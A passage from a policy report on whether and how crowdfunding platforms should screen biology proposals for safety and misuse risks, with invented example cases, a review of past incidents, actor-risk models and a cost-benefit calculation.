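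A rejected applicant can try another site. NTI suggests that signatories to the Compact might share records of research they have declined to fund, which would make this harder. But a shared list of names could count against an innocent person for years. Platforms could routinely share anonymous descriptions of the projects they declined, and pass on a name only when an expert has confirmed a serious concern and the law allows it.

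### Three proposals

The following cases are invented, as are their costs and the experts' advice.

A botany student wants $2,400 to sequence DNA from dried moss in her university's collection and find out whether two similar mosses belong to the same species. The specimens are dead, she won't modify anything, and the collection's curator is responsible for the work. The project doesn't need expert review, so a staff member reads the form and the draft in ten minutes and publishes the page that afternoon. When the campaign succeeds, the platform confirms her university email address and pays the full amount.

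The retired teacher asks for $3,000 to compare tomato varieties, a project that involves growing leaf mould in a spare room. NTI's rapid screening would clear her because leaf mould is no threat to public health. The platform's form raises two small issues, which are that the mould isn't on the pre-approved list and that she plans to grow it at home with nobody else responsible.

A staff member asks a plant pathologist whether this matters. He replies that the mould is already common locally, but that she could still carry spores from her spare room into healthy plots. On a short call, the teacher turns out to understand her plan well and to have no idea how to dispose of the cultures. The platform approves the project with conditions:

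- She grows the mould in a local college's teaching laboratory, where a technician agrees to be responsible for safety and disposal.
- She publishes her ranking of the varieties, but her map shows only general areas and not individual plots.
- She asks before working with a different mould.

She adds the college's $200 fee to her target. The first payment covers the fee and her sampling supplies, and she receives the rest when the technician confirms the bench is ready.

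This is a lot of review for a tomato project, so a sensible platform would reuse the result. If the pathologist thinks the mould is safe to grow at home with a few simple precautions, the platform can add the mould and those precautions to the list, then take only minutes to clear the next gardener who wants to grow it.

**A free design tool.** A programmer with no laboratory wants $12,000 to build an AI tool that suggests improvements to the harmless viruses doctors use to deliver gene therapy. He plans to let anyone download it. NTI's rapid screening only tells the funder to use other guidelines, because the project is done entirely on a computer. The platform's form asks about sharing software, and his answer sends the proposal to a closer review.

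The draft links to his early code, so staff keep the draft private and send it to two experts before launch. The experts work through CEPI's questions about who could misuse the tool and how much it would help them. They also look at Carter and Butchello's examples, in which a model for designing a common gene therapy virus falls into the second-highest of four risk levels. At that level, people should get the full model only after the developer has checked their identity and reason for using it. The checks can be lighter if people use the tool through a website or other service the developer controls, because the developer can then monitor their use.

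The experts might recommend funding the tool as an online service with registered users, and having someone independent test it before release. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access responsibly. The platform could also let the programmer add the cost of running the service to his funding target. If he insists on a free download, the platform should decline the project, and he can appeal. The platform has to decide before the release, because he can't take the full model back once people have downloaded it.

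The experts might instead find that the tool adds nothing to what is already available, and clear it. Whatever they decide, they should explain their reasons in writing, because a score alone can hide large differences in risk. RAND warns that its own risk grid can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance of disaster in the same box.

### Who should do the work?

| Who | What they do well | Main weakness | Best job |
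|---|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | They see every proposal and control the page and the money | They may not recognise an unfamiliar hazard | First check, identity, payment |
| Shared expert service | It can cover many fields and see cases from several platforms | It needs funding, and someone has to set it up | Flagged proposals and appeals |
| Applicant's institution | It knows the laboratory and can supervise the work | Unaffiliated applicants have none, and it may not see the public page | Confirming laboratory safety |
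| AI triage with human decisions | It can explain an unfamiliar organism or technique in seconds | It makes too many errors in both directions to decide alone | Helping staff with the first check |

Platform staff should make the first check, since they have to read the project page anyway. They need a day or two of training and somebody to call. Platforms could share expert reviewers, because a single platform would struggle to keep its own busy. If ten platforms each received 110 biology proposals a year and sent 5% of them for expert review, the reviewers would receive 55 a year, or about one a week. That is enough to keep a small group in practice, and they would also notice an applicant who took the same project from site to site.

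An institution's approval should count in an applicant's favour without replacing the platform's check on what goes public.

AI could help staff understand a proposal, but pasting it into a public chatbot could send its private attachment to another company. The platform should use a service whose provider agrees not to keep the text or train on it, and should leave out the most sensitive details. A person should make every decision, including whether to clear a project.

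No shared screening service seems to exist for open funding platforms. A platform that wants to start screening now could pay two or three biosafety professionals per case, much as iGEM hired a company to read its teams' safety forms.

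## Is screening worth its costs?

A short, cheap screen is probably worth having to prevent accidents and keep hazardous details off public pages. It is much harder to justify as a defence against people who want to cause harm, because they don't have to raise money in public or describe their plans truthfully. Nobody has measured how much harm a platform's screening would prevent, so there is little evidence for or against it.

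### Why check at the funding stage?

A funder sees a plan before anyone has bought materials, when changing it costs almost nothing. In 2018 NTI complained that funders had no specific requirements to evaluate biological risks. It proposed that researchers identify those risks while designing an experiment and explain in their funding proposals how they would reduce them.

For an unaffiliated applicant, the platform may be the only reviewer. Nongovernmental sources pay for more than half of US research and development, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Hackers of doom* (2018), and federal reviewers never see much of that work. *Funding the future?* (Katz, 2020), a philosophy thesis, argues that science crowdfunding lacks the accountability built into ordinary grants and shouldn't remain a "Wild West".

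How much a platform's screening adds depends on the country. In Germany, anyone who does genetic engineering outside a licensed facility risks a fine of up to €50,000 or three years in prison (Kolodziejczyk and Malone, 2018). A platform's check matters less there, though the law wouldn't affect the retired teacher's leaf mould, which she doesn't plan to modify. Most countries are much less strict. The 2021 Global Health Security Index, cited in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Preventing catastrophic bioterrorism*, found that 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research.

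Careless projects are also more likely than malicious ones. One database had recorded only 107 bioterrorist incidents by 2017, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going viral*, whereas a beginner can throw live cultures in the kitchen bin without meaning any harm. A well-meaning applicant will usually answer a question about waste truthfully and accept a cheap fix, so even a ten-minute check can do some good.

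*How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes only about 5% of the risk of a catastrophe that kills a substantial fraction of humanity to well-meant accidents. The figure is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is plausible, because making something that destructive would probably take deliberate effort. Misuse is therefore the more serious problem, but accidents are more common, and a funding platform is much better placed to deal with them.

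### Has a crowdfunded biology project ever hurt anyone?

There seems to be no documented case of a crowdfunded biology project injuring or infecting anyone, or letting a harmful organism escape.

The closest case is a 2015 Indiegogo campaign for a gene-editing kit. Josiah Zayner, a biohacker with a doctorate in molecular biophysics, raised over $70,000 that autumn and sold 250 kits for editing the genes of bacteria at home, according to Scientific American's *Mail-Order CRISPR Kits Allow Absolutely Anyone to Hack DNA*. His company, The Odin, kept selling them online. In March 2017 a Bavarian health authority warned that two of the company's kits contained bacteria that can cause disease, some resistant to several antibiotics.

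In *Risk related to the use of ‘do-it-yourself’ CRISPR-associated gene engineering kit* (2017), the European Union's disease agency, ECDC, rated the risk of infection as low for healthy users and the wider public health risk as very low. The assessment mentioned no actual infections. According to *Germany launches a legal battle against the DIYbio CRISPR-Cas9 kit* (Chardronnet, 2017), The Odin replied that the kit could have been contaminated at any time between shipping and testing, but accepted that it had not given the kit an expiry date.

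The authority had tested kits ordered after the campaign, so crowdfunding was only indirectly involved. Nobody can spot contamination by reading a project page, but a reviewer in 2015 would have noticed that living bacteria were going to people's homes, and could have asked for quality checks and an expiry date before Indiegogo paid out. The company might have kept up those practices later.

The lack of documented harm is only mildly reassuring. People who have accidents often have reasons to keep quiet, and an infection from a home experiment might look like any other. The number of projects is also small. Experiment has hosted more than 3,000, and if half were biology and half of those were funded, as in the early data, about 750 went ahead. Even if none of them caused harm, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 750, or one project in 250, by a standard rule of thumb for the upper limit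 at 95% confidence.

The past may also be a poor guide if more people take up biology. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported on a 2016 workshop that found self-regulation in community laboratories was working well, but also that an "unfortunate incident" would become more likely as the community grew.

### Which people should a platform fear?

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple model to compare biohackers, disgruntled researchers and governments as sources of biological risk. In the model, a harmful event happens only if an actor succeeds at every step in a chain. Actors with more "power", roughly skill and resources, are more likely to succeed at each step, but they are rarer than weak ones.

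A simplified version has two groups and a fixed chance of success at each step:

expected successes = number of actors × (chance per step)^(number of steps)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million amateurs each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, 100 well-resourced groups each have a 90% chance, and they all try.

| Steps in the chain | Successful amateurs | Successful groups |
|---|---|---|
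| 6 | 1 | 53 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 |

With six steps, nearly all the danger comes from the groups, although amateurs outnumber them 10,000 to one. With three steps, it comes mainly from amateurs. AI could therefore change who poses the most danger if it removes steps or makes them much easier.

Real steps differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest one limits an actor most. If AI made five of the six steps trivial but the sixth still stopped all but one amateur in a million, only about one amateur would succeed, as before.

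Researchers disagree about whether such a step exists. *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) argues that for the agents that could do the most harm, one step is vastly harder than the rest, and only well-resourced groups acting deliberately could complete it. Montague therefore opposes broad limits on access to biotechnology and would rather have intelligence agencies look for large weapons programmes. If Montague is right, screening $3,000 projects does almost nothing to prevent a global catastrophe, though it could still prevent an infection or a ruined crop.

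Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, quantifies a similar chain. He estimates the current yearly chance that a person acting alone has the ability, intent and luck to cause an epidemic at about 0.15%, with a plausible range of 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI greatly improved people's laboratory skills and planning, and nobody added safeguards, he estimates that the number of capable people would rise from 89,000 to 981,000 and the yearly risk to about 1%. Eleven reviewers gave somewhat lower median figures, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

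Righetti's inputs also show the shift that Sandberg and Nelson described. Multiplying the number of capable people in each group by the share likely to try gives the group's expected number of attempts. People with doctorates in laboratory biology account for roughly 70% of attempts today but only about 20% in the AI scenario. Most of the rest come from science and engineering graduates, who are each much less likely to try but far more numerous.

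That scenario requires a trial showing that AI raises graduates' success rate at a demanding laboratory task by ten percentage points. The large trial of mid-2025 models found no such gain among novices, though newer models may do better. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the barriers to an attack are hard to identify, and that knowing whether AI is lowering them is even harder.

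At a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some experts emphasised that chatbots help a wider range of people, while others worried that AI design tools would let sophisticated groups do more. Cassidy Nelson, who co-authored the 2020 model, now thinks the field pays too much attention to lone terrorists using viruses. Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that this leaves threats from states and terrorist groups badly under-examined. States and organised groups are unlikely to need crowdfunding.

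### Would dangerous applicants go elsewhere?

Someone planning an attack could save $3,000 from a salary, and a platform can't do much about that. They could also ask for money to study something harmless, and the platform's checks on identity and laboratory would catch only some of these applicants. The best argument for screening despite these gaps is that it is mainly for honest people, who make up nearly all applicants and have little reason to lie about where they plan to work.

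Honest applicants can also leave if they think the rules are unreasonable, as the Glowing Plant team expected to do after Kickstarter's 2013 rule. An Indiegogo spokesperson told Popular Science at the time that her site had no gatekeeper, and two years later it hosted the gene-editing kits. Kickstarter's rule may not have influenced the choice of Indiegogo, but the campaign shows that a large platform would still host projects offering living material for home use.

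Moving from Kickstarter to Indiegogo can lower a project's chance of reaching its funding goal, though. Popular Science cited figures from the time showing that 44% of Kickstarter projects reached their goals, compared with about 10% on Indiegogo. Moving probably hurt projects less than this gap suggests, because the two sites attracted different projects and Indiegogo could pay out even when a campaign fell short.

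Displacement is worst when a platform refuses applicants outright. An applicant who can keep her campaign by adding a $200 laboratory fee has much less reason to start again on a smaller site. If platforms agreed to ask the same few questions, applicants would have even less reason to move, but those most determined to avoid review would still go elsewhere or fund their own work.

### Who bears the burden?

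People who use crowdfunding often have the fewest alternatives. Katz notes that young researchers and those from less affluent backgrounds are likely to fail when they apply for traditional grants. Amateurs also have to resolve safety questions alone, while university scientists can refer them to a biosafety officer.

Screening could hurt applicants in poorer countries most. If a platform required official dual-use approval from every applicant, it would shut out people in most of the world, because their governments have no office that could give it. The platform could avoid this by accepting other evidence and paying for expert review, but if it passed the cost on to donors, every campaign would be slightly harder to fund.

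Having no review process can be worse for amateurs than having one. *About DIYbio.org*, a history of the amateur biology movement, reports that iGEM excluded amateur teams in April 2009 because of safety liability and had no formal framework for teams outside institutional laboratories. The amateurs responded by organising a safety working group. A funding platform without screening might likewise ban home biology after one bad news story. A modest screen could therefore protect amateurs' access to funding, but only if it approves them, so platforms should publish how many unaffiliated applicants they turn down.

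### Private rules and public pages

Screening also gives a private company power over which science goes ahead. After Kickstarter introduced its rule in 2013, Glowing Plant's leader, Antony Evans, complained that the company hadn't consulted his team or told them about the change. Popular Science worried that stem cells or vaccines might be next to prove too controversial.

Platforms already choose which projects can raise money, even if they choose to check nothing, so the question is how they should use that power. The Glowing Plant project shows one way to misuse it. *DIY Biology and the Case of the Glowing Plants* (Racine, 2016) reports that some scientists opposed the project partly because they considered its aims frivolous. Those aims may well be frivolous, but donors can decide whether to fund them. A safety reviewer should ask only what could go wrong and how to prevent it. If platforms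 published their review questions and allowed appeals, staff would find it harder to disguise dislike of a project as concern about its risks.

Another objection is that flagging a project can draw attention to a dangerous idea. Even a platform that keeps its flags private can't stop a rejected applicant from quoting the reviewer's reasons in an online complaint. This is a real drawback of screening and a good reason to settle most concerns by quietly changing the project's page.

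Readers are a poor substitute for screening, though some people would leave the job to them because anyone can examine a public proposal. Readers notice unpopular projects more reliably than unsafe ones. Even the petition against Glowing Plant appeared a month after the campaign opened, which would be far too long to leave an information hazard online.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a platform screens 2,000 biology proposals a year at $30 each, enough for perhaps half an hour of staff time per proposal. If it hopes to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 billion, screening pays for itself once it reduces the yearly chance of that disaster by:

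2,000 × $30 = $60,000

$60,000 ÷ $1,000,000,000 = 0.00006, or 0.006 percentage points

That amounts to preventing about one disaster every 16,700 years. Whether screening can do this depends on how much risk the platform's projects pose in the first place. If they had a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster each year and screening removed a tenth of that risk, it would prevent $100,000 of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs. If the chance were 0.001%, even a perfect screen would prevent only $10,000 of expected harm a year, which is less than it costs. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

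Assuming a bigger disaster makes the cost-benefit calculation more favorable but no more informative. Righetti's central estimate is 2,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics started by lone attackers. At the $8.75 million per life he uses, those deaths represent a loss of $17.5 billion a year, so screening would cover its $60,000 cost if it reduced the risk by one part in 290,000. Almost any safety measure could pass that test. Screening might still prevent none of those deaths, because the attacker may never apply to the platform for funding.

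The $60,000 also leaves out some costs. Sending 5% of proposals to an expert at $300 each would add $30,000. If the form discouraged 12 good projects worth $5,000 each, that would add another $60,000, for a total of $150,000.

Ordinary accidents give a more useful test. If one costs $50,000 in medical care, clean-up and lost crops, the platform would have to prevent about one a year to cover the basic $60,000, or three a year to cover the full $150,000. If half of the 2,000 proposals were funded, the clean record on Experiment would be consistent with anything from no accidents to about four a year. Basic screening could therefore pay for itself by preventing small accidents alone, but full screening would have to prevent most of them even if there were four a year. Preventing rare, larger accidents would strengthen the case for screening, since stopping one $5 million outbreak of crop disease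 every 83 years would also cover the basic cost.

### Accidents, published hazards and misuse

Screening can help guard against accidents, deliberate misuse and information hazards. *Unmet Expectations* (2025), a survey of life scientists, takes this division of risks from the World Health Organization.

Preventing accidents is the most practical reason to screen. Applicants want to avoid accidents too, the questions are simple, and many of the remedies are cheap. The evidence that screening works for this purpose is indirect, because no platform seems to have compared accident rates with and without it. Such evidence is good enough for a one-page form but would be a weak basis for requiring every applicant to hire a biosafety consultant.

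There is also a strong case for keeping hazardous information off public pages, although it will matter for very few projects. The platform controls what it publishes, but it can't take knowledge back once people have read it. Well-meaning applicants will usually agree to remove details that donors don't need. Staff should be especially careful with proposals to create or demonstrate something dangerous as a warning to other scientists. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* argues that publishing such work usually isn't worth the hazard, since well-meaning scientists are unlikely to produce a catastrophe by accident. The post makes an exception for mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

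Deterring misuse is the weakest reason to screen. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that the steps towards a harmful event need to be difficult and hard to bypass, and a crowdfunding check is easy to bypass. There is also little evidence that attackers have usually relied on research funding. Most of the Swiss scientists consulted for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018) thought misuse of biological material was a very low risk compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. The only large case of research-related misuse they identified was the anthrax letters of 2001, and the government scientist investigators blamed already had a laboratory. A platform may occasionally stop a malicious applicant who is careless or wants the respectability of a grant, but it shouldn't set its budget or rules expecting this to happen often.
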